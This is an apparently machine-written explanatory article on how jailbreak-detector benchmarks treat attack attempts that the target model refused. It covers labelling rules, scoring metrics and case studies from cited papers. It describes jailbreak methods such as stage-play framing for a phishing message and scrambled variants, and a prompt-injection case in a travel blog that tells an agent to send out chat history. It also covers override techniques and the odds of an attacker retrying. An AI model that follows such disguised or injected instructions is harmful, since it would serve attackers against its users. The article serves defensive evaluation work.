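# Jailbreak benchmarks and the treatment of refused attack attempts in detector evaluation

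## Jailbreak attempts, refusals and detectors

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, including requests for help with fraud, weapons and malicious software. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt that a person or program writes to make such a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The model that receives the prompt is called the target model. Some operators also use a jailbreak detector, a separate classifier that flags prompts for the operator to block or examine more closely.

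Researchers test a detector on a benchmark, a collection of prompts labeled as attacks or benign, and count how many of each it flags. Attempts that the target model refused are hard to classify because they were meant to get harmful content but produced none. The benchmark builder has to decide how to treat them, and the detector's published scores depend on that decision.

### From a request to a verdict

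A user who asks a model to write a text message that would trick a bank's customers into giving away their passwords is making a direct harmful request, and a well-trained model declines. A jailbreak attempt disguises the same request, for example as a scene in a stage play where a swindler writes the message. Besides such fictional framing, attacks may rely on translation, persuasion, splitting the request into parts, or strings of characters that an optimisation program has found. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, call the disguise the exploit and the harmful request the payload. Users can share one exploit and use it with many payloads.

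Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, writes the rest of the chain in symbols. An attack J turns a harmful question q into a prompt p = J(q), and the target model M turns the prompt into a response r = M(p). A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, returns a verdict on the pair (q, r). The pair includes the original question but not the disguised prompt. In the stage-play example, the judge must decide whether the response contains a message that a swindler could send.

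The model can respond to the request for a play in three ways. If it declines, the prompt is a refused attempt. If it writes a scene in which the swindler boasts of a cunning message that never appears, the response is empty compliance, which means it does not refuse but gives nothing useful for the harmful request. If the scene contains a usable message, the prompt is a successful attack.

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak safeguards by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the detector's decision from the judgment of whether an attack worked. Its JUDGE function takes the response and the harmful objective and returns "true" if the attack worked and "false" otherwise. Its Assess function represents the detector, taking whatever information is available to it and returning "allow" or "block". An attack on a protected system succeeds only when Assess returns "allow" and JUDGE returns "true".

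The two answers can easily differ, since an operator may want the stage play flagged even though the target model would have refused it. Wang and colleagues write success as a probability because a model's responses to the same prompt vary from one run to the next. A second model may also answer a prompt that the first one refused. Detectors often have to classify a prompt before the target model has responded. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) reflect this in their notation in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*. Their detector reads the target model's internal representation of a prompt before any response goes out, and they use the success label Y only offline.

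Researchers differ on how a detector should treat failed jailbreak attempts. Piet and colleagues require their prompt detector to block every successful jailbreak and leave it "free to classify unsuccessful jailbreak attempts as either benign or malicious". Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, interpret their detection rates as "detection of attack prompts rather than harmful outputs prevented". Each position is coherent, but scores from one cannot be compared with scores from the other without adjustment.

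### The kinds of prompt in a benchmark

A benchmark may hold six kinds of prompt, which the bank example can illustrate.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign | A request for a text message that reminds a client of an appointment | Benign |
| Boundary benign | A question about how to recognise messages that fish for passwords | Benign, though it resembles a harmful request |
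| Direct harmful request | A plain request for the fraudulent message | Harmful; an attack in some benchmarks only |
| Refused attempt | The stage play, which the model declines to write | Open to dispute |
| Empty compliance | The stage play, written without the message | Open to dispute |
| Successful attack | The stage play with a usable message | Attack |

A reader can recognise the first three kinds from the prompt alone. Telling a refused attempt from a successful attack requires a response from a particular target model on a particular run.

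Boundary benign prompts are harmless prompts whose wording or subject resembles that of a harmful one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call them pseudo-malicious in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and give the example of a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. *TERM* (2026) lists two public sets of these prompts, XSTest with 250 prompts and OKTest with 300 test prompts. Target models sometimes refuse such prompts, an error known as over-refusal, so a refusal does not by itself show that the prompt was an attack. Some prompts are hard for people to classify too. Zhang and colleagues cite a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and a thief could ask almost the same question.

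Papers differ on whether a detector should flag direct harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues want a strong detector to flag them along with jailbreak prompts, and *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) includes them among the attack scenarios on which it reports detection. Piet and colleagues treat it as an error when a monitor calls a prompt a jailbreak merely because its payload is toxic, since they want to detect the exploit and a direct request doesn't contain one.

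Jailbreak tactics can also be applied to harmless requests. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used them to rewrite both harmful and benign requests. Their training data contain 4,339 benign prompts in adversarial form, each with matched refusals and compliances. Whether these prompts count as attacks depends on whether a builder labels them by the jailbreak tactic or by the underlying request. *WildGuard* separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. The paper justifies the refusal label with the question "How to kill a Python process?", to which a refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless, so a label for response harm cannot distinguish them.

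Empty compliance is common enough to inflate counts of successful attacks. Mu describes JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 responses to jailbreak attempts from which the makers had already removed the refusals. Human labellers judged 73 of them successful, about 22 per cent. A judge that equated "did not refuse" with "succeeded" would have counted all 330. *JailMeter* (2026), by the makers of the set, requires a successful response to show an understanding of the malicious intent and answer it completely. The human labellers for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for compliance and relevance to the attacker's original goal and, on technical subjects, enough detail for an expert to assess the response's accuracy. The same response may therefore count as empty compliance under one standard and as a success under another.

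### Three kinds of detector

Wang and colleagues sort detectors by whether they act on the prompt before the target model runs, on the model's internal signals while it runs, or on the response. A refusal means something different for each type of detector.

A detector that reads only the prompt does not see whether the target model refused. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use a second language model that reads each prompt several times and votes on whether it asks for something dangerous or tries to trick the target model. Each vote to reject adds two points, each vote to accept subtracts one, and the system blocks the prompt if the total is positive. They tested it on 159 harmful requests, making 5,000 variants of each by scrambling words, changing capitals and adding noise, for 795,000 prompts in all. The target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct,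 gave a harmful answer to 26,946 of them, or 3.4 per cent. The researchers then drew 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures at random. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet reading the prompts, the detector blocked 99.9 per cent of the successes and 99.5 per cent of the failures. Similar rates are to be expected, since the successes and failures differ by little more than typographical noise. The experiment covers only one type of attack, and a small model decided which variants had succeeded, with only a visual check by the researchers.

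Detectors that read a model's internal signals are more closely tied to the outcome, because they observe the computation that produces either a refusal or an answer. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token at every layer. HiddenDetect, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, compares the last token's hidden state with a "refusal vector", a direction associated with responses that begin with words such as "Sorry". It flags the prompt when the two point in sufficiently similar directions. Refused attempts might well score higher than successful ones, since successful attacks did not trigger a refusal. If so, a benchmark full of refused attempts would overstate the detector's ability to catch successful attacks.

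Other internal-signal detectors are designed to predict whether the model's response will be harmful. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to do this from the output probabilities at the first five token positions. Such a classifier should not flag an attempt that the model refuses. Candogan and colleagues built their attack sets entirely from prompts that had succeeded against the model in question, so their detection rates don't show how the classifier handles failed attempts.

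For a detector that checks only the response, a refusal is harmless text. The detector is right to let it through, but a benchmark that counts every attempt as an attack would record a miss. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their "pass guardrail rate", the share of attempts that get past the detector. For prompt and internal-signal detectors, they count malicious requests that the detector classifies as benign, and for response detectors, they count responses whose harmful content the detector misses.

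Deployed systems mix these types. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A classifier that runs on the model's internal activations and needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stage that uses more compute. One component, the exchange classifier, assesses the prompt first and then the response in light of the prompt, so it can flag the stage play before the target model can refuse it. The activation classifier's training labels apply to the whole exchange and mark whether it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal.

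### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag it when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a benchmark holds 200 prompts labelled as attacks and 1,000 labelled benign, with these invented results:

| | Labelled attack | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives (FN) | 980 true negatives (TN) |

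A detector's detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of labelled attacks it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of labelled benign prompts it flags.

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{160}{200} = 0.80 \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{20}{1000} = 0.02$$

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that carry the attack label, and accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classifies correctly.

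$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{160}{180} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} = \frac{1140}{1200} = 0.95$$

Precision and accuracy depend on the share of prompts that are attacks. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.83 on this benchmark. If only one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the same TPR and FPR would give a precision of about 0.04, or roughly 25 false alarms for each attack caught. Operators therefore need very low false positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, a figure that includes any genuine attacks it caught.

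AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack prompt A gets a higher score s than a random benign prompt B, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s(A) > s(B)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(A) = s(B)]$$

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detector of Zhang and colleagues on 500 suffix attacks against Llama-2-7B-chat and found an AUROC of 0.942. At a threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false positives, the detector caught 11.4 per cent of the attacks. When they lowered the threshold, the measured false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent and the detector caught every attack. The AUROC was high because the attack scores lay in a narrow band above the great majority of benign scores, but most of that band was just below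 the first threshold.

Some measures combine detection with the outcome of the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate the share of attempts that both succeed and escape detection by multiplying the attack success rate by (1 − TPR). The product is correct only if the detector misses successful attempts at the same rate as it misses the attempts used to compute the TPR. For example, if 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed and a detector flags all 900 failures but only 40 of the successes, its TPR over all attempts is 0.94. The product then predicts 6 undetected successes, but the actual number is 60.

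The formulas above all take the labels as given, but the benchmark builder decides how to label refused attempts. That decision changes a detector's results even if its scores and threshold stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues' detector blocked 99.5 per cent of the failed attempts, which they call "Replicated Safe". They count these blocks as correct because the detector is meant to stop attempts as well as dangerous requests. A builder who took the word "safe" literally and moved the same prompts to the benign set would record a false positive rate of 99.5 per cent on them, and one who dropped the prompts would record no result for them. This choice matters more as target models get better at refusing. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely succeeded in preliminary runs, so with targets like these nearly all the attempts a builder collects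 are failures.

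## Deciding what label a refused attempt should get

Suppose a benchmark builder sends a target model the stage-play prompt from the bank example, and the model refuses. The builder can treat the prompt in four ways, and each has a different effect on the scores of a detector that flags the prompt.

| Rule | Treatment of the refused stage play | Effect if the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt labelling | Stays in the benchmark as an attack | Raises the detection rate |
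| Success-only labelling | Leaves the benchmark | None |
| Outcome labelling | Counts as a negative, together with the benign prompts | Raises the false positive rate |
| Separate reporting | Stays out of the main score | Raises a second rate that covers refused attempts only |

Some papers do not state which rule they follow, and a reader has to infer it from the data.

Attempt labelling requires only the prompt. The other rules also require a target model, its response and a judge's verdict, so the choice of judge becomes part of the benchmark. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares two judges on a validation set of 38,947 judgments. The mean attack success rate was 51.3 per cent with a keyword judge, which searched each response for refusal phrases, and 22.6 per cent with a language model as judge. The two judges ranked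 the target models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so a researcher who only wanted to rank the models could use either. But a benchmark builder needs verdicts on individual prompts, and a filter using the keyword judge would keep more than twice as many prompts as one using the language model.

Empty compliance probably accounts for part of that gap. It also makes removing refusals different from keeping only successes, as the JailMeter-Eva responses show. A builder who reports having "removed failed attempts" could have done either.

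### Counting every attempt as an attack

A detector often has to act before the model responds. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe an agent that reads websites to plan a holiday. An attacker has hidden instructions in a travel blog for the agent to send the user's chat history elsewhere. Meta's detector, PromptGuard 2, scans the page, and if it finds the attack, the system drops the page before the agent's model reads it. The model has no chance to refuse, so the label cannot sensibly depend on whether it would have.

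Chennabasappa and colleagues restrict PromptGuard 2 to "explicit jailbreaking techniques", such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, requests to adopt an unrestricted role, and formatting that imitates the system's internal markers. This is a narrow form of attempt labelling, because the label depends on the technique and not on whether the content is harmful. A command to ignore all safety rules would count even if a harmless question followed, but a direct request for the fraudulent bank message would not. They tested the detector on a private benchmark and mention neither a target model nor a check of responses. Both omissions would be expected if the label depends on technique, but outsiders cannot inspect the prompts to confirm that it does.

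Attackers can try again after a refusal. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, 3.4 per cent of the scrambled variants succeeded. If each try independently had that chance, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. The earlier refusals are useful evidence to an operator who can act against the account.

A small calculation shows how much this evidence can be worth. Suppose that the operator suspends an account as soon as the detector flags one of its prompts, and that the attacker keeps trying until that happens or a harmful answer comes back. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt would succeed, *d_S* the chance that the detector flags an attempt that would succeed, and *d_R* the chance that it flags one that the model would refuse. Then

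$$\Pr[\text{harmful answer before suspension}] = \frac{s(1-d_S)}{s+(1-s)\,d_R}$$

Suppose that 3.4 per cent of attempts would succeed (*s* = 0.034) and that there are two hypothetical detectors. One flags half of all attempts, so *d_S* and *d_R* are both 0.5. The other flags half of the attempts that would succeed and none of the rest. Both detect 50 per cent of attempts on a benchmark of successes alone, so the benchmark cannot distinguish them. But an attacker gets a harmful answer before being flagged about 3 per cent of the time against the first detector and 50 per cent of the time against the second. The difference would be smaller in practice because real attackers can open new accounts and real attempts are not independent.

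A third reason for attempt labelling is that a prompt that one model refuses may work on another. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this for models that accept images as well as text. Its test set holds 528 jailbreak samples from three public collections and 218 benign samples, and the paper uses the same collections for two tasks. In the detection task, a detector scores each input. In the defence task, four target models respond with and without protection, and GPT-4o-mini labels each response to a jailbreak sample "Attack Success" or "Attack Failure" according to whether it contains refusal phrases. Without protection, the models refused the following shares of the jailbreak samples.

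| Target model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28% | 52% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27% | 46% | 54% |
| CogVLM-chat-v1.1 | 14% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 64% | 83% |

On FigStep, GPT-4o-mini refused 64 per cent of the samples and CogVLM refused 18 per cent. Even if GPT-4o-mini refused every sample that CogVLM refused, it alone refused 46 per cent of the samples. So at least 72 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's refusals were on samples that CogVLM did not refuse. Some of CogVLM's responses to those samples may have been empty compliance, since the judge tested only for refusals.

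Nian and colleagues do not state how they treat refused attempts in detection, but the same figures help to infer it. They describe using the success-or-failure prompt to score responses in the defence task and do not mention using it to select samples. If they had filtered the shared collections for successes against any one of the four models, that model would have refused almost nothing. All four refused a substantial share, so refused attempts very probably remain in the detection test as attacks. The detector also compares each input with a store of unsafe concepts and does not use a target model, so there is no obvious model against which to define success.

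*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) also appears to count refused attempts as attacks. The paper does not mention removing failed attempts from its test set, and its discussion of JailGuard, a competing detector, indicates that refused attempts stayed in. JailGuard sends eight altered versions of a prompt to the target model and flags the prompt if the responses differ enough. When the model refuses all eight, the responses agree, so JailGuard lets the prompt through and the benchmark records a miss. The researchers observed this with a set of image attacks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected most of the time, and they note that the outcome is "actually safe". They also warn that consistent refusals by LLaVA may have led them to underestimate JailGuard.

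JailGuard provides the clearest case against labelling by attempt alone. It misses attacks that are refused on every altered version of the prompt, and also attacks that succeed on every version, because in both cases the responses agree. A single detection rate counts the harmless and dangerous misses together, so a reader cannot separate them.

Attempt labelling also requires readers to recognise an attempt, and intent is harder to see than the argument for the rule implies. A playwright might submit the same stage-play prompt for an actual play. Rao and colleagues' harmless requests in adversarial form are similarly ambiguous. Attempt labelling also counts attempts so garbled that no model could act on them. If a detector recognises these easily, each one raises its detection rate without making anyone safer.

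A benchmark can end up with two rules for labeling refused attempts, as Piet and colleagues' does. They allow their prompt detector to classify unsuccessful attempts either way. But they labeled attacks from online forums by reading the prompts for reusable exploits, without checking whether a model complied, so a detector that classified an unsuccessful attempt from this set as benign would be scored as wrong. For the benign set, they ran real user prompts through the model Mistral, used a moderation tool to flag toxic responses, and read the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced them. They removed the 54 jailbreaks they found. A jailbreak that Mistral refused would probably have passed this check and stayed among the 19,650 benign prompts. The number of such cases is unknown and may be small, but the same kind of prompt could be labeled positive in one half of the benchmark and negative in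 the other.

### Keeping only the successes

When the target model refuses a prompt, a detector that misses the prompt has let nothing harmful through. This is a reason for a benchmark builder to keep only successful attempts, so that the test focuses on attacks the model failed to stop. For the same reason, a builder can leave refused attempts out of the main score and report them separately.

Piet and colleagues make this argument in detail for their active monitor, a second system that searches for new exploits. The monitor first discards every prompt whose response a moderation tool classifies as harmless. For the rest, it separates the exploit from the payload, combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, and reports a jailbreak if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that the first step will miss unsuccessful jailbreaks.

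They give three reasons why a jailbreak might draw a harmless response. The exploit may not work on the model, the moderation tool may have made a mistake, or the payload may have been too mild to produce anything toxic. They argue that the first case does no damage because the model already resists the exploit. In the other two, an exploit that works and becomes popular should eventually produce a harmful response, which the monitor will catch.

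The argument is persuasive for exploits that many people share, which Piet and colleagues study. It is less reassuring about an attacker who tests an exploit on a mild request, sees that it works, and then uses it once for its real purpose. The monitor can notice the harmful prompt only after the model has responded to it. The claim that the model "already resists" an exploit also applies only to the current model. Piet and colleagues treat the deployed model as fixed, but an operator who replaces it with a weaker or cheaper one loses the protection that made those misses harmless.

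Candogan and colleagues apply success-only labelling most strictly. They generated attacks for each target model, used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to check whether each had succeeded, and kept only those that had. All detectors for a given model are tested on the same prompts, which makes comparisons within a model fair, but comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the filter leaves each with a different set. The test set for Llama 2 has 1,100 attacks of two types, optimised suffixes and automatically evolved prefixes. Vicuna's has 875 attacks and adds persuasion and prompts written by another language model, while GPT-4's has only 40 attacks.

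The small set for GPT-4 limits precision. For a detector with a true detection rate of 90 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 9 percentage points with 40 attacks and 2 points with 1,100. Success-only labelling therefore gives the least precise results for the models that are hardest to attack, unless the builder generates far more attempts.

The filter also leaves some doubt about what Candogan and colleagues' classifier has learned. They say it is meant to predict whether the output will be harmful, but elsewhere they propose a classifier to decide "if an attack has been attempted or not". A refused attempt is an attack that produces no harmful output, so these two tasks would label it differently. With no refused attempts in the training or test set, a classifier that recognised every attempt could get the same score as one that recognised only those leading to harmful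 output.

0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty programme for jailbreaks, also keeps only successful attacks when it tests its prompt classifier, SusFactor, on JailbreakBench. Its test consists of 338 successful attacks and 100 benign prompts. The company calls it "unsound" to label failed attempts benign, because "a failed jailbreak still contains harmful content a guardrail should flag". That reason would also justify keeping the failed attempts and labelling them as attacks, arguably more directly than it justifies removing them. Removing them avoids the wrong label, but the test then doesn't measure whether SusFactor flags failed attempts, as 0DIN says a guardrail should.

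0DIN also tests SusFactor on prompts from WildGuardTest, where the label records whether the prompt is harmful, regardless of how the target model responded. The set includes 455 harmless prompts in adversarial form. One of the company's two detection rates therefore covers attacks that worked, while the other covers harmful prompts in general. 0DIN is reporting on its own product, but an academic comparison that combined existing benchmarks could just as easily create the same mismatch.

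### Counting refusals as negatives

Outcome labelling appeals to operators whose models already refuse most attacks and who want to know what a detector adds. A detector that flags only what the model would have refused adds very little, and under outcome labelling it would score badly, with a low detection rate and many false positives. Researchers who train probes on hidden states to predict whether an attack will succeed also need outcome labels.

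The added protection itself does not require refused attempts to be negatives, however. If *N* attempts reach the system and a share *s* would succeed, the detector prevents

$$N s\, d_S$$

harmful answers, where *d_S* is again its detection rate on the attempts that would succeed. The rate at which it flags refused attempts does not enter the formula. A success-only benchmark can estimate *d_S*, and the success rate comes from the target model. Outcome labelling adds a penalty for flags on attempts that the model would have refused anyway.

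Whether that penalty is reasonable depends on what happens after a flag. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, flagging an attempt that the model would refuse wastes some computing power. If a flag sends the prompt to a human reviewer, the burden is greater, though the reviewer might want to know about a persistent attacker. If a flag simply blocks the prompt, it does almost no harm, since the attacker gets one kind of refusal instead of another. A false positive on an ordinary user's appointment reminder is a much more serious error, but outcome labelling counts both in the same false-positive rate.

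Researchers can measure added protection more directly by running the model with and without the defence. This comparison does not require them to label refused attempts as benign. In Nian and colleagues' defence task, CogVLM refused 40 per cent of the JailBreakV-28K samples unaided and 75 per cent when their detector added a warning to suspicious prompts. If the warning never turned a refusal into an answer, the defence stopped 35 of every 60 attacks that the model would otherwise have answered.

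*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model bypass layers in which a classifier finds strong signs of a jailbreak. A jailbreak prompt counts as a true positive if the output is disrupted or benign, and as a false negative if it is harmful. Of 100 jailbreak prompts, 78 were true positives. Unless all 100 had succeeded against the unprotected model, some of those true positives come from the model's own refusals, so a comparison with that model is essential. Outcome labelling, by contrast, gives the detector no credit for a refusal.

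The main objection to outcome labelling is that the label depends on the target model as well as the prompt. In Nian and colleagues' data, 82 per cent of the FigStep samples would be positives if CogVLM were the target and 36 per cent if GPT-4o-mini were, assuming that every response other than a refusal counted as a success. Switching the target model could therefore make a detector look better or worse even if its scores and threshold stayed the same.

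Under outcome labelling, labels also change when developers update a model. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's label stays the same over time, which lets them measure how well an old detector catches new attacks. This is reasonable for their attack labels, which record whether a prompt contains a jailbreak. It would fail for outcome labels because, as they point out, developers train their models to refuse known exploits. After such an update, every prompt that used the exploit would move from positive to negative. A detector that still flagged those prompts would produce more false positives, although neither the detector nor its inputs had changed.

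Labelling prompts by outcome also creates a problem for detectors that read only the prompt. Armstrong and colleagues' successful and failed variants would get opposite labels despite being nearly identical. A prompt classifier would have little text to learn the difference from, and even identifying intent perfectly would not help. A detector that uses the target model's internal signals has a better chance, but a prompt that succeeds on three runs out of ten still has no single correct label.

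0DIN's objection is weaker than these. It depends on the view that a guardrail should flag harmful content, which a researcher who wants to predict harmful responses can consistently reject. Unstable labels are a problem under either view. Outcome labelling is still usable if the builder fixes the target model, its settings and the judge, and applies the results only to that combination. But it is a poor basis for a public benchmark that other researchers will use with other models.

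### Reporting refused attempts separately

A builder can avoid much of the dispute by leaving refused attempts out of the main score and reporting the detector's flag rate on them separately. Armstrong and colleagues come close to this by reporting one rate for the successful variants and another for the failures. Readers who care only about harmful responses can use the first rate, and those who also want to catch failed attempts can use both.

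Separate reporting is the only rule that lets readers work out a detector's score under all four rules, provided the builder publishes how many successful, refused and benign prompts the benchmark holds and how many of each the detector flagged. Readers cannot recover the separate rates for successful and refused attempts from a single detection rate over all attempts, and a success-only benchmark contains no information about refused attempts.

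The second figure would also have clarified the JailGuard results. A low flag rate on attempts that the model consistently refused would have suggested that the misses were harmless, and an operator could tolerate them as long as the model stayed the same. A low flag rate on successful attacks would have suggested dangerous misses, which would be a reason to choose another detector.

Reporting refused and successful attempts separately still requires a target model and a judge. The builder has to decide which attempts were refused, and an error moves a prompt from one rate to the other. Empty compliance also needs either its own group or a place with the refusals in a group whose name makes this clear. If the target model refuses nearly everything, the main score may rest on a few dozen successes, as it does for Candogan and colleagues' GPT-4 set. The much larger refused group would give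 a more precise rate, but that rate cannot replace the one on successes.

Readers may also ignore the second figure. Leaderboards usually rank systems by one number, and a detector's developer has an incentive to quote the more flattering of the two. This is a problem of presentation, and a benchmark's builder can partly address it by printing the two rates side by side.

### Which rule suits which use

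For blocking, reporting detection rates separately for successful and refused attempts works best when the detector protects one known model. The rate on successes shows whether the detector stops attacks the model would have answered, and the rate on refused attempts indicates how much protection would remain if the model became less resistant to attacks. An operator has more reason to use attempt labelling when the detector protects several models, or one that changes often, because no single set of outcomes describes the system.

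| Rule | Use it suits best | Reason | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt labelling | Watching for repeat attackers | A refused attempt is early evidence about an account | Harmless and dangerous misses count equally |
| Success-only labelling | Finding new attacks that work | Analysts can concentrate on exploits that the model does not yet resist | The prompt set depends on the model and judge, and may be small |
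| Outcome labelling | Measuring added protection when redundant flags are costly | A flag on an attempt that the model would refuse lowers the detector's score | The labels can change whenever the model does |
| Separate reporting | Blocking prompts to one known model | Readers can see the detector's performance with and without the model's help | It requires a judge and a second published rate |

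## Collecting the attack prompts

Benchmark builders can label only the attempts they collect. Most take attack prompts from older datasets or attack programs, both of which often exclude failed attempts before labelling. The builder may then label every prompt as an attack, as under attempt labelling, even though the set contains very few prompts that the original target model refused.

### Where the prompts come from

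Many attack sets start from a list of harmful requests in plain words. Two common lists are AdvBench (2023), which has 520 requests, and HarmBench (2024). The requests are not disguised, so on their own these lists test only whether a detector flags direct harmful requests. Researchers still build new attacks from them, as Zhang and colleagues did with AdvBench in their 2026 paper.

Reusing a popular list can put the same requests in a detector's reference data and in its test set. Zhang and colleagues' detector compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, 100 of which are AdvBench requests. AdvBench also supplies material for the test prompts, although Zhang and colleagues say that the reference and test prompts come from different datasets. If the attacks drew evenly on all 520 AdvBench requests, about 19 per cent of them would disguise a request whose plain version is in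 the bank. It is unclear whether this helps the detector, which looks for departures from the pattern of benign prompts.

Other builders use stored results instead of running attacks themselves. JailbreakBench (2024) publishes prompts that automated attacks produced, and 0DIN used it for one of its tests. But stored prompts can stop working. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the success rates that attack papers had reported. They mention differing definitions of success, newer models that resist older attacks, and attacks that work poorly on models other than the one they were optimised against. The model a builder wants to protect may therefore refuse a prompt that was stored as a success.

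Prompts from forums show which jailbreaks people share. JailbreakHub contains prompts posted on Discord, Reddit and similar sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Such a collection leaves out exploits that people kept private and, presumably, most of those they tried and abandoned. Many posts also contain an exploit without a payload, because the posters expect readers to add their own.

Logs of real use come closest to the traffic a deployed detector would see, but for privacy reasons companies rarely release them, and the public ones contain few attacks. Piet and colleagues removed 54 jailbreaks from their benign prompts, about 0.27 per cent of their sample from WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. At that rate, collecting 500 attacks would take some 180,000 prompts, though the true share may be higher because their check would probably have missed refused jailbreaks.

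A builder can also write or generate attempts to fit the benchmark. This is the easiest way to cover rare subjects and unusual combinations, such as the harmless requests in adversarial form that Rao and colleagues made. But the builder then decides how common each type of attack is in the set, and the average detection rate depends on that decision.

### What an automated search throws away

An automated attack usually tries many versions of a prompt. It may use a second language model to revise the wording after each refusal, or keep only the most promising candidates from each round. The attack commonly stops once a judge labels a response harmful, and it may save only the final prompt, which leaves the earlier refused attempts out of the dataset.

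The effect can be large. If each try succeeds independently with probability *s* and the program gives up after *K* tries, then for each harmful request

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = 1-(1-s)^K \qquad \text{Expected tries} = \frac{1-(1-s)^K}{s}$$

Suppose that each prompt has a 10 per cent chance of success (*s* = 0.1) and that the program works through 100 requests, stopping on each one at the first success or after 20 tries (*K* = 20). It sends about 878 prompts, of which 88 succeed and 790 fail. If it saves only the last prompt for each request, the file contains 88 successes and 12 failures. The success rate is therefore 88 per cent in the file, compared with 10 per cent among all the prompts sent. In a real search the tries are not independent, because each revision is meant to improve the prompt's chances, but the saved file would still contain too few failures.

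A deployed detector would have to handle all 878 prompts. Its detection rate on the saved 100 may not carry over to the rest, and it is hard to guess whether the rate there would be higher or lower. Early versions could be easier to detect because the program has not yet polished them, or harder if the program adds conspicuous text as it goes.

Papers can accurately describe how they sampled attack prompts without mentioning any earlier selection for success. Zhang and colleagues say they drew 500 prompts at random for each attack and mention no success filter. Several of their attacks are searches that revise or select candidates, so some prompts were probably selected for success before the random draw. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this selection by keeping every variant they made, including the failures.

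### The assembly of JailbreaksOverTime

Piet and colleagues document their selection of attacks in unusual detail. They wanted to know how quickly a detector becomes outdated, so they needed attacks with known dates. Their benchmark, JailbreaksOverTime, has about 3,900 attacks from February to December 2023. About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a former website for sharing exploits, and most of the rest from JailbreakHub.

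JailbreakChat's users voted exploits up or down based on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site. They excluded exploits that needed several turns of conversation or had no marked place for a payload, leaving 76.

They then simulated the prompts that people might have sent. For each day they made ten draws, and each draw had an even chance of representing a novice or an experienced user. Novices chose exploits in proportion to their net votes, and experienced users chose in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. If exploit *i* has *v_i* net votes and gains *g_i* votes a day, its chance of selection on one draw is

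$$\Pr[i] = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(v_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(v_j,0)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\max(g_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(g_j,0)}$$

Suppose the site lists three exploits. The first has 300 net votes and is gaining none, the second has 100 and is gaining 20 a day, and the third has −50 but is gaining 5 a day. Their chances of being selected are 37.5, 52.5 and 10 per cent. If the third stopped gaining votes, its chance would fall to zero.

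Piet and colleagues present this procedure as a model of users' choices, and they describe net votes as a signal of an exploit's cumulative success. The procedure also filters for success, because an exploit that most voters reported as a failure rarely enters the benchmark. This filter is rough, since votes depend on which models the voters were using, and some people may have voted for a prompt because it was famous or funny.

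Piet and colleagues also treat the day an exploit received the most net votes as the day it first appeared, and they ignore its earlier history. This gives each exploit a clear starting date but removes the period when only a few people were trying it, which is probably when an operator would most like to catch it.

JailbreakHub needed more manual work. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 prompts, removed duplicates to leave 2,674, and then narrowed these to just over 900.

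| Step | Prompts removed | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the deduplicated prompts | – | 2,674 |
| Use keywords to find role-play written for a single purpose | 1,036 | 1,638 |
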